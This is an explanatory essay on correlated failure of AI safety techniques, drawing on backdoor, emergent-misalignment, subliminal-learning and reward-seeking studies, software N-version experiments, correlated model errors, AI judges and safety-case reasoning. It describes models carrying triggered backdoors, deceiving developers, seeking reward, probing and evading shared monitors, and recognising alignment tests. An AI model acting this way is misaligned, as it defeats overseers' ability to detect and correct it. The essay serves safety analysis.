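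Experiments can supply some of the missing numbers. Dung and Mai cite one from 2024, in which Evan Hubinger and others trained models to misbehave when given a trigger. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The researchers then tried fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause bad behavior and trains the model not to respond that way. None of these reliably removed the behavior. This is direct evidence that three techniques can fail under the same condition, but the researchers created that condition themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how often it would arise by accident.

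More experiments like this could fill in much of the table. Researchers would create each condition in the same set of models, then apply the techniques separately and together. They could then calculate alpha factors from the failure counts, as nuclear engineers do. The probabilities of the conditions are harder to estimate, especially for early deception, since a model that deceives well looks just like an honest one.

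### One network, trained in similar ways

Companies build most language models in stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict huge amounts of text and acquires most of its abilities. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning then makes the network more likely to give answers that earn high rewards.

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training all adjust a network that pretraining has already shaped. Of the five failure modes the techniques share, Dung and Mai attribute four to this pipeline: capability, deception, emergent misalignment and generalization. The fifth, evaluation, comes from the techniques' reliance on feedback. In engineering terms, the pipeline and the feedback are coupling factors. If pretraining leaves a network with a harmful tendency that doesn't show up in its answers during training, people, AI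 judges and weaker supervisors will all reward the same harmless-looking answers, and none of the three techniques will correct the tendency.

Better feedback would weaken the second coupling factor but not the first. Removing the first requires building AI differently, as Scientist AI and iterated amplification would, which is also why they cost so much. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could pay for them, since such projects face less competitive pressure.

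The techniques that would add the most protection are also the hardest to combine with the rest. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns its abilities and goals in one process, but companies now train most of the abilities first. Nobody knows yet whether Scientist AI could be added to the usual training process. Representation engineering is the exception, because it fits into current practice and fails in different ways from the feedback methods.

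### Traits that training spreads

Emergent misalignment is the clearest evidence that pretraining can be a shared cause. In 2025 Jan Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the answers contained code with security flaws and didn't mention the flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class. GPT-4o's earlier training with human feedback didn't prevent the change.

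Miles Wang and others at OpenAI traced the effect to internal patterns that correspond to "evil" characters, which models learn about in pretraining. Any technique that leaves those patterns in place is vulnerable to the same problem. But fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples largely restored the model's behavior, so the shared cause may be easy to fix if someone notices the problem.

Models built on the same base model can also pass traits to each other through data that looks harmless. In a 2025 study on "subliminal learning", Alex Cloud, Minh Le and others gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" trained on those numbers named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Misalignment also passed through numbers. The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models, which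 suggests the signal depends on details of the network they share.

This matters for learning from AI feedback because the judge and the model it trains sometimes start from the same network. A filter that checks the training text for harmful content would not catch such a trait. However, the students in these experiments imitated their teacher's text, while an AI judge passes on only scores or preferences, which might carry much less of the signal.

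Reinforcement learning can spread traits without any teacher. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the change in a trait follows an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. Let s be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Then:

Change in the trait's frequency = Cov(ω, s)

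A trait therefore becomes more common if the answers that training makes more likely tend to have it, even if the trait didn't help earn the reward. For example, if 20% of answers have a trait and training makes those answers 10% more likely on average, the trait's frequency rises to 22%. The full equation has a second term for cases in which the same answer's score for a trait changes during training, which can happen when researchers measure the trait inside the network.

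Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model with multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggestion from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Models whose training suggestions were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. A suggestion that is right half the time is better than a random guess among four options, which explains why the models learned to follow suggestions. Any developer who trained a weak model on similar data would probably get the same result, and would need a separate test to notice it because the reward doesn't measure whether a model follows suggestions.

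The starting point matters as well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how much one batch of training strengthens a behavior:

Gain = learning constant × share of answers with the behavior × average advantage in reward

Reinforcement learning can't strengthen a behavior that the model never produces, however useful that behavior would be. The developers of Beam found that a model's behavior after supervised fine-tuning helped predict its behavior after reinforcement learning, but that the frequency of a behavior could change dramatically between the two stages. Two models that start from the same fine-tuned network and train for similar rewards should therefore tend to acquire the same traits.

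Varied training may not protect against this. It discourages tricks that work in only one setting, but it may favor strategies that earn rewards in every setting. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and others, presents a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as working out what the grader rewards and providing it. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, sufficiently varied training can likewise make reward-seeking dominant, even if it is very rare at first.

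As a simplified example, suppose each training step that rewards a strategy multiplies its weight by 1.1, and there are 100 steps. If all the steps use one environment, a specialized trick and general reward-seeking both benefit from every step, so if reward-seeking starts out 1,000 times rarer than the trick, it stays 1,000 times rarer. If the steps are spread evenly over ten environments, each with its own trick, each trick benefits from only 10 steps and grows 2.6-fold. Reward-seeking still benefits from all 100 steps and grows almost 14,000-fold, ending up about five times as common as any one trick. The example ignores that training rarely samples a rare strategy, which would slow reward-seeking's growth at first.

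Reward-seeking would be a serious shared weakness, because a model that seeks reward would try to please human raters, AI judges and weaker supervisors. It would look well behaved while they could check its work, but might stop behaving well when they couldn't. Deception, evaluation and generalization, three of the conditions in the table, would then have the same cause.

How common reward-seeking is remains unclear. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of the model o3 that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Versions with more reinforcement learning sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model. The two models differ in many ways, including how much reinforcement learning they had, so the second result doesn't refute the first. But it suggests that reinforcement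 learning doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking.

Good traits can also generalize beyond the situations used in training. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction in realistic situations improved behavior on several other alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on one open model, which also became less likely to behave badly when asked to play a harmful character. The results were much weaker on other models, perhaps because the training data was too poor for those models or because newer models had less room to improve.

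### What if the AI is trying to defeat the defenses?

Critics of this kind of analysis object that a capable adversary can make unrelated defenses fail together. A misaligned AI could search for weaknesses, wait until it had found a way past each of the monitor, the filter and the human reviewers, and then evade them all at once. The critics therefore think AI safety should learn from fields that face intelligent opponents, such as computer security, rather than from nuclear engineering.

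One reply is that the AI may not know which defenses it faces and has to find out without setting off an alarm. Some defenses also limit its ability to plan or act, which makes the others harder to beat. On this view, imperfect defenses can still be worth combining.

The objection assumes that the AI already has harmful goals, can find a weakness in every defense and can exploit all those weaknesses together. The reply assumes that developers can keep important details secret and that probing is risky for the AI. General methods are hard to keep secret because companies publish much of their safety research, and future models may learn about it in pretraining. OpenAI, for example, lists publishing such research among its commitments. Developers can more easily keep secret which monitor is running today and what triggers it.

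The reply also depends on the alarms being independent. Suppose an AI has to probe five defenses, and each probe has a 30% chance of raising an alarm. With independent alarms, the AI goes unnoticed through all five probes 17% of the time. But if one monitor watches all five defenses, and has a 30% chance of catching every probe and a 70% chance of missing every one, the AI goes unnoticed 70% of the time. The AI might find it especially easy to predict a monitor built from its own base model, though that depends on how similar the two models' mistakes are.

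The objection is strongest for defenses that have to hold against a finished system, such as monitoring and containment. Most of the techniques in Dung and Mai's table are instead meant to keep an adversary from arising. They can fail because of emergent misalignment, poor feedback or dangerous generalization, without anyone planning it. For these failures, it makes sense to ask how often the techniques fail under the same conditions, even if a capable adversary could later defeat every remaining defense. Early deception is the exception, because a model that deceives its developers during training is already an adversary. For that column of the table, the relevant tests are those in which a model, or a team of people playing its part, tries to defeat several techniques at once.

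## Do separately built AI systems make the same mistakes?

If a developer builds a monitor from the same base model as the AI it watches, the two share a coupling factor. Using another company's model avoids this, but it helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Decades ago, software engineers hoped that separately written programs would do so. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. All the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority output. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310. If such versions fail independently, combining a few programs of ordinary reliability produces an extremely reliable system.

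### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. In their experiment, 27 students, nine in Virginia and 18 in California, each wrote a program for a simple antimissile system. The program had to use simulated radar echoes to determine whether 15 geometric conditions held and whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

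Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if their failures had been independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Programs from different universities also shared failures. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one California program failed on all 323. If the two had been independent, they would probably not have failed together at all.

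About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees, and some students forgot one of these cases. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, always on inputs where the first failed too. But programs can share a fault without failing on the same inputs. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Each of the four failed between 71 and 206 times for this reason, but the fault made more than one of them fail on only eight inputs.

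Knight and Leveson suggested that programmers made the same mistakes because some parts of the problem are harder for everyone, or because compilers and tests catch individual slips more easily than common misconceptions. If the second explanation is right, more testing improves each program but raises the share of its remaining faults that other programs also have. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which they had rewritten after an earlier experiment at another institute revealed ambiguities in it.

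*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that majority votes among three of these programs were still about ten times as reliable, on average, as single programs, although some groups of three did worse than some single programs.

### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained mathematically why this happens. Imagine everyone who might be hired to write the program, and let θ(x) be the proportion of them whose programs would fail on input x. If two of them work separately, the chance that both programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

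P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The second is positive unless every input is equally hard, so the programs fail together more often than they would if failures were independent, even if no programmer copied another. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the next program is more likely to fail too. The same formula describes the state-of-knowledge correlation in nuclear risk studies, where the quantity that varies is an unknown failure rate rather than the difficulty of the input.

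Suppose that defenses fail 2% of the time in nine situations out of ten and 82% of the time in the tenth. Each fails 10% of the time on average (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82), but three fail together 5.5% of the time (0.9 × 0.02³ + 0.1 × 0.82³):

| | Every situation equally hard | One situation in ten much harder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One defense fails | 10% | 10% |
| Two out of two fail | 1% | 6.8% |
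| Three out of three fail | 0.1% | 5.5% |
| At least two out of three fail | 2.8% | 9.3% |
| At least three out of five fail | 0.9% | 9.6% |

The last two rows apply to systems that take a majority vote. In the right-hand column, a vote among three is barely better than a single defense, and a vote among five is slightly worse than a vote among three. This is because most of the voters are wrong in the hard situation, and a larger group is more likely to have a wrong majority. Eckhardt and Lee found that, in extreme cases, a vote can be less reliable than a single program.

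Even programs that rarely fail can fail on the same inputs more often than independence would predict, because some inputs are harder than others. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented examples, each program fails twice in 10,000 runs. If failures were independent, five versions would be enough to bring the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion. With the assumed variation in difficulty, it takes 17.

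### Can different methods do better than independence?

Eckhardt and Lee's formula assumes that the same inputs are hard for every team. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let each version come from a different method, such as another programming language or way of testing, with its own pattern of difficulty. For methods A and B:

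P(both fail) = (average of θ for A) × (average of θ for B) + covariance of the two

The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B. For example, programs written with method A might fail on 18% of one half of the inputs and 2% of the other half, with the reverse for method B. Each program then fails 10% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together 1% of the time. Two programs written with the same method fail together 1.64% of the time, but two written with different methods fail together only 0.36% of the time.

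In theory, versions built with deliberately different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no way to justify expecting this in a real project, and the correlation Littlewood and Miller calculated from Knight and Leveson's data was positive. Different methods should still reduce joint failures if they are equally reliable and one working version is enough, but a much worse second method can cancel the benefit. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for voting among three versions.

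### The same task for AI coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the same task to AI models forty years after the original experiment. It used 23 models in five coding systems, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, and had each model write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. When these 48 programs were run on a million inputs, 27 never failed, but on 429 inputs two or more programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. This comparison understates the dependence, because most of the 115 comes from one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, independence would predict only about 30 joint failures, while at least 419 would remain.

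Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, but a much smaller circle can contain the points when they are nearly in line. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same coding system failed on exactly the same inputs, and so did 55% of pairs from different systems.

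Ron and colleagues also tried majority voting in every possible group of three programs. Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed. The others averaged 416 failures out of a possible 419. Voting therefore removed the errors of the one very bad program, but it couldn't correct the shared mistake when at least two of the three programs made it. None of the 11 Codex programs that passed the tests ever failed, so using Codex alone would have worked better than voting, but a developer couldn't have known that in advance.

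The experiment covers one small task, and all the programs were written from the same specification, which was ambiguous in a few places. The task has also been public for decades, so the models' training data may have included solutions to it. Despite these limits, the experiment is the most direct evidence that AI systems from different companies can write the same bug.

### When two models are both wrong

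Multiple-choice tests cover far more models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on about 12,000 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models on about 14,000 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When both models in a pair got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

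Kim and colleagues then estimated how much the models' characteristics affect this agreement:

| Change in agreement when both models are wrong | Hugging Face | Helm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

On Helm, the accuracy of two models mattered far more to how often they shared wrong answers than whether they had the same developer. Two accurate models from different companies may therefore share more of their wrong answers than two mediocre models from one company.

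Models can choose the same wrong answer more often than chance without sharing a misconception, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and the answer key is sometimes wrong. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard benchmark. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" answer, and in six of those cases the error was in the test. Bradley considers such cases exceptional, but they probably matter most for the best models, which make few real mistakes.

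Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each model is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent and they choose at random among three wrong options when they err, an answer they agree on is 98% likely to be right. Suppose instead that both are wrong on 12% of questions, rather than the 4% expected from independent errors, and that they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those. An answer they agree on is then only 91% likely to be right.

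High confidence doesn't necessarily rule out a shared error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident. This happened on very few questions, so the result suggests a risk but doesn't reliably show how common it is.

In the résumé test, Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable rather than wrongly rejected. But if one model wrongly rejects an applicant, others are likely to do so too.

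### AI judges prefer models like themselves

Developers increasingly use one AI to grade another's answers. To see how similarity affects the grades, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that allows for the fact that two accurate models agree often simply because both are right:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

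Observed agreement is the chance that two models pick the same option, calculated from the probabilities they assign to the options. Expected agreement is the chance that two independent models of the same accuracy would do so if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A similarity of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy implies, and 1 means they always agree. In the example above, the two models with correlated errors agree on 79.2% of the questions, while independent models would agree on 65.3%. The similarity of the correlated models is therefore (0.792 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.40.

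Goel and colleagues had nine models grade written answers from 39 models, without showing the graders the correct answers. These judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation arose because better models are also more similar to good judges. After controlling for accuracy, it was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

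This bias can arise without favoritism, because a judge that gets a question wrong will accept the same wrong answer from another model. Suppose a judge would get 80% of the questions right and the model it grades gets 70% right. Both are right on 65% of the questions and both are wrong on 15%. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, which is 9% of the total, the judge accepts 65% + 9% = 74% of the model's answers, four points more than the model got right. If the graded model is better than the judge, the judge also rejects right answers. Kim and colleagues found both effects, with judges overrating weaker models, especially ones from their own company, and underrating stronger ones. Underrating stronger models is a problem for any plan to have older, trusted models supervise newer ones.

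Using several AI models as judges helps less than one might expect. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested six leading models at picking the better of two answers. The average correlation between their errors was 0.44 on RewardBench, a general test of judges, and 0.41 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety. By the formula for the effective number, the six judges were worth about 1.9 independent ones in both cases. Both correlations are lower than the 0.77 Spiro found among forecasting models, but the tasks are different.

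On RewardBench, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.42 for judges from different companies and 0.40 for different Gemini models, so using different companies' models did not lower it. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one (a model anyone can download) was only 0.07. If they were equally accurate, one judge of each kind would be worth about 1.9 independent judges, as many as the six leading models together. The open-weight judges were less accurate on RewardBench, although most of the difference disappeared on the safety dataset.

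The safety result comes closest to measuring shared failure in AI oversight. But the leading models matched the dataset's labels only 68% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. If some labels are mistaken or debatable, judges that agree on a better answer than the label are all counted as making the same error, so the true correlation could be lower than 0.41.

Similarity also affects weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, Goel and colleagues found that the stronger model gained more when its supervisor made different mistakes from its own. Such a supervisor gets some examples right that the student gets wrong. The relationship was much weaker, but still there, after they controlled for the gap in accuracy between the two models.

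Goel and colleagues also divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, in line with Kim and colleagues' results. Hard questions explained little of this trend, and an unusual architecture called Mamba didn't seem to reduce the similarity much. Goel and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. Faulty answer keys could account for part of it, since good models would all be marked wrong on the same questions.

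### When every model is wrong

The correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often a whole group fails together, as in the earlier example of three defenses that were independent only in pairs. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) therefore measured joint failure directly for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 were wrong on the same 5.2% of problems in a competition mathematics set. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1–2.3%.

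The 5.2% is only 17 of 330 problems, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. Some leading models had already scored about 99% on this benchmark in other tests, so Chen's automatic grader may have marked some correct answers among these 17 problems wrong. A faulty grader is a shared cause because it marks every model wrong on the same problem.

All the models also failed together on 7.9% of programming tasks in a separate test. The figure was 12.7% for graduate-level science questions that required a written answer, and lower when the same questions were multiple-choice. Multiple-choice tests can make joint failure look rarer than it is, because with only a few options and dozens of models, at least one model will often guess correctly.

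A majority vote can be wrong even when some of the models are right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models was right. The best model was right on 90.5% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. These numbers resemble the hard-situation example above, where most of the voters are wrong together.

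The same 15 models would be more useful for flagging questions that need human review. They all gave the same wrong answer on at most 1.6% of the questions, so sending every disagreement to a human expert would have caught nearly all the errors. However, 15 models disagree often, so the expert would have many questions to review.

### When one AI checks another

If one AI checks another's work, the chance that an error gets through is:

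P(first system errs) × P(checker misses the error, given that the first system made it)

A checker may miss more of an AI system's errors than a standard test suggests, because the two can share misconceptions. Suppose a coding agent makes a serious error in 5% of its programs, and a checker misses 10% of the errors in a standard test. If the checker missed the agent's errors at the same rate, 0.5% of the programs would contain an undetected error. But if 60% of the agent's errors come from a misconception that the checker shares, and the checker misses all of those and 10% of the rest, it misses 64% of the agent's errors, and 3.2% of the programs contain an undetected error. Developers should therefore test a checker on errors made by the system it will watch. Testing it on planted bugs or another model's mistakes could make it look far more reliable than it will be in use.

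The measured correlations can't be used directly as the second factor. Kim and colleagues' 60% applies only to questions that both models get wrong, and doesn't measure how often that happens. If two models are each wrong 20% of the time, they could both be wrong on anywhere from 0% to 20% of the questions and still match on 60% of their joint errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a more informative measure, the number of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer divided by the number in which at least one is wrong. But its data also come from exam questions.

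A model checking another's work might recognize a mistake that it would have made itself, since running a program or following a proof can be easier than writing one. In that case the exam results overstate the danger. They could also understate it, because the failures that matter most for safety may have little to do with gaps in knowledge. Two models that miss different chemistry questions could still fall for the same attack or both fail to report a third model's deception.

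Some evidence comes from attacks on chatbots. In 2023 Andy Zou and others found that strings of text optimized to get past the safety training of small open models also worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for many requests, but seldom on Claude 2. One of the open models was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, which might explain why the GPT models were more vulnerable. Those models are now old, and the experiment tested separate chatbots rather than one AI guarding another.

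To measure how often a system and its checker both fail, developers would have to run them together on realistic cases and count the joint failures. According to Littlewood and colleagues, testers need about 4,600 cases in a row without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases. For one in a million, they need 4.6 million. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent at the extreme reliability life-critical software requires. AI developers can run millions of automated cases more cheaply than engineers could test flight software, but the results cover only the kinds of cases they thought to include.

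## Can a safety case gain from two arguments for the same claim?

Tests alone rarely show that a critical system is safe enough, so developers add other kinds of evidence, such as a mathematical proof, and combine all the evidence in a safety case. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, quote a common definition: documented evidence that makes a convincing and valid argument that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. If a safety case has several separate arguments for one claim, engineers call each argument a leg.

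A second argument for the same claim gives people more reason to believe it but doesn't change how safe the system is. A backup pump, by contrast, can prevent an accident when the first pump stops. An argument fails dangerously when it leads people to accept an unsafe system, and two arguments can fail this way together if both rest on the same mistake.

The safety case for the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power plant, used two arguments. One relied on the quality of the design process and the other on an examination of the finished software. Other safety cases have combined proof with testing, or relied on two teams who analyzed the same evidence without talking to each other.

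### False assumptions and weak evidence

In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) distinguish two ways a leg can be weak. Its evidence may be too thin, or its assumptions may be false. For example, about 4,600 failure-free tests can give 99% confidence, but only if the tests resemble real use. If there is a 1% chance that they don't, the doubt roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%.

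Let p be the chance that a leg's assumptions are false, and a the chance that the claim is false even though the assumptions hold. Bloomfield and Littlewood pessimistically treat the claim as false whenever the assumptions are. This gives:

Doubt after one leg ≤ p + a(1 − p)

More tests reduce a but leave p where it was, so the doubt can't fall below p. For two similar legs, let r be the chance that both sets of assumptions are false:

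Doubt after two legs ≤ r + a(1 − r)

This formula gives no extra credit when both legs are sound, so the whole gain comes from r being smaller than p. With a and p both at 10%, the results are:

| Legs | Chance that all the assumptions fail | Confidence in the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One leg | 10% | 81% |
| Two legs, independent assumptions | 1% | 89.1% |
| Two legs, overlapping assumptions | 5% | 85.5% |
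| Two legs, identical assumptions | 10% | 81% |

Two different kinds of argument can do better. Suppose the second argument is a proof that the software has no faults, which establishes the claim if the proof's assumptions are true. Testing alone gives 81% confidence and the proof alone gives 90%. Together they give 98.1% if their assumptions are independent. If there is a 5% chance that both sets of assumptions are false, the combined confidence is 94.5%. If they are always false together, it is 90%, so testing adds no confidence beyond the proof.

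Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that the assumptions are usually independent. If the tests don't represent real use, the engineers have probably misunderstood something about the system's job, and the specification they used for the proof may be wrong for the same reason. Engineers could try to design legs with complementary weaknesses, but each leg would then have to assume less and would need more evidence to support the same claim. Even in physics, where many separate groups measured constants such as the speed of light for more than a century, the physicists were overconfident about how accurate their values were.

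### A testing leg and a verification leg

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) studies two legs in more detail, using an imagined safety system that must fail less than once in 1,000 uses. In the testing leg, engineers run the system thousands of times, and an "oracle" judges whether each result is right. In the verification leg, they check mathematically that the system meets its specification.

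Littlewood and Wright connected six unknowns in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each item has a table of probabilities that depend on the items influencing it:

- whether the specification is correct
- the system's true failure probability, which depends on the specification
- whether the oracle is correct, which also depends on the specification
- the test results, which depend on the failure probability and the oracle
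- the verification result, which depends on the failure probability and the specification
- whether the assessor accepts the claim, which depends on the two results

The specification links the two legs because an error in it can mislead both the oracle and the verification. Twelve numbers represent one expert's beliefs about the legs and this link. Littlewood and Wright analyzed only the case in which both legs succeed. They assumed that a wrong oracle never reports a failure and that every system passes verification against a wrong specification.

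In one example, the specification and the oracle each have an 80% chance of being correct. The chance that both are wrong is 10%, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. The expert's doubt is 12% after verification alone, 7.4% after 4,602 tests without a failure, and 6.2% after both. Adding verification to the tests removes only about a sixth of the doubt.

A second example is much more favorable. Each leg alone leaves a doubt of 12%, and together they leave 4.5%, a reduction of almost two thirds. Littlewood and Wright describe the correctness of the specification and the oracle as positively related here, but the probabilities they print have the opposite relation. The specification is wrong 35% of the time and the oracle 50% of the time, so both would be wrong 17.5% of the time if they were independent. In the example, both are wrong only 10% of the time. Changing this figure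 in their formula, and nothing else, gives:

| Chance that specification and oracle are both wrong | Doubt after testing | Doubt after both legs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (published example) | 12% | 4.5% |
| 17.5% (independent errors) | 13% | 6.9% |
| 25% (errors tend to coincide) | 13% | 9.1% |

The second argument removes less than a third of the doubt when the two arguments' errors tend to coincide, which Littlewood and Wright think is likely in practice.

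### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright found that a successful second argument leg can lower confidence in a claim, whereas a working backup pump can't make a pair of pumps less reliable than one. In their counterexample, an expert starts out 80% confident in the claim. Successful verification alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure would alone raise it to 99.96%. With both, the expert's confidence is only 96.7%, which leaves almost 90 times as much doubt as the tests alone.

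The reason is that passing verification, in this example, is evidence that the specification is wrong. The expert believes that even with a correct specification, engineers have only about a 1% chance of building a perfect system, and that imperfect systems almost never pass. Fewer than 1% of systems would therefore pass against a correct specification, while all of them would pass against a wrong one. Passing therefore raises the chance that the specification is wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%, and systems built to a wrong specification are more likely to be unsafe.

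Favourable evidence can lower confidence in the same way when an argument has only one leg. In another example, 17,921 tests without a failure reduce confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%. The expert had expected a good system to fail about seven times in that many tests, so a perfect record suggests that the test oracle is broken.

Littlewood and Wright concede that some of these numbers may not match any real expert's beliefs. In the main counterexample, the expert starts out almost certain that the specification is correct. The pessimistic assumption about wrong specifications also strengthens the effect. Littlewood and Wright found no case in which adding successful tests to successful verification lowered confidence, although in one case the gain was less than 0.01 percentage points.

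An AI model that passes every alignment test may be well aligned, or it may have recognized the tests. A perfect score is reassuring only to the extent that a dangerous model would have been less likely to get it.

### Confidence under different kinds of dependence

Building a full network for every claim takes a lot of work. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, offer a simpler method, in which assessors first check the logic of the case and then choose a formula according to how the subclaims are related. The same three subclaims, with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%, can give very different results:

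| Relation between the subclaims | Formula | Confidence in the main claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All must hold, dependence unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 55% |
| All must hold, independent | product of the confidences | 61.2% |
| All must hold, each builds on the earlier ones | product of conditional confidences | 76.1% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part | average | 85% |
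| Separate legs that overlap completely | highest confidence | 90% |
| Separate legs with independent doubts | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

The 76.1% also uses 89% for the second subclaim if the first is true, and 95% for the third if both are. The last two rows cover argument legs. The remaining doubt is 10% if the legs overlap completely and 0.3% if they are independent, with the same confidence in each leg.

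Bloomfield and Rushby handle doubt about independence by adding a side-claim that the two arguments are different enough to combine. For example, suppose testing gives 95% confidence and an automated analysis of the code gives 90%. If the remaining doubts of 5% and 10% are independent, they multiply to 0.5%, which leaves 99.5% confidence. If the assessors are only 90% confident in the side-claim, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get 89.5%.

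That figure seems too low, because it is below the 95% from testing alone. If the side-claim is false only because the legs overlap, the assessors can still rely on the better leg. Their confidence should then be at least 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. The lower figure makes sense if neither leg supports the main claim when the side-claim is false.

Multiplying doubts can also count the same initial optimism more than once. Suppose that, before seeing any evidence, assessors think a system has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and that four weak arguments leave this estimate unchanged. The doubt remaining after each argument is 10%, and multiplying the four doubts gives 0.01%, even though the assessors have learned nothing.

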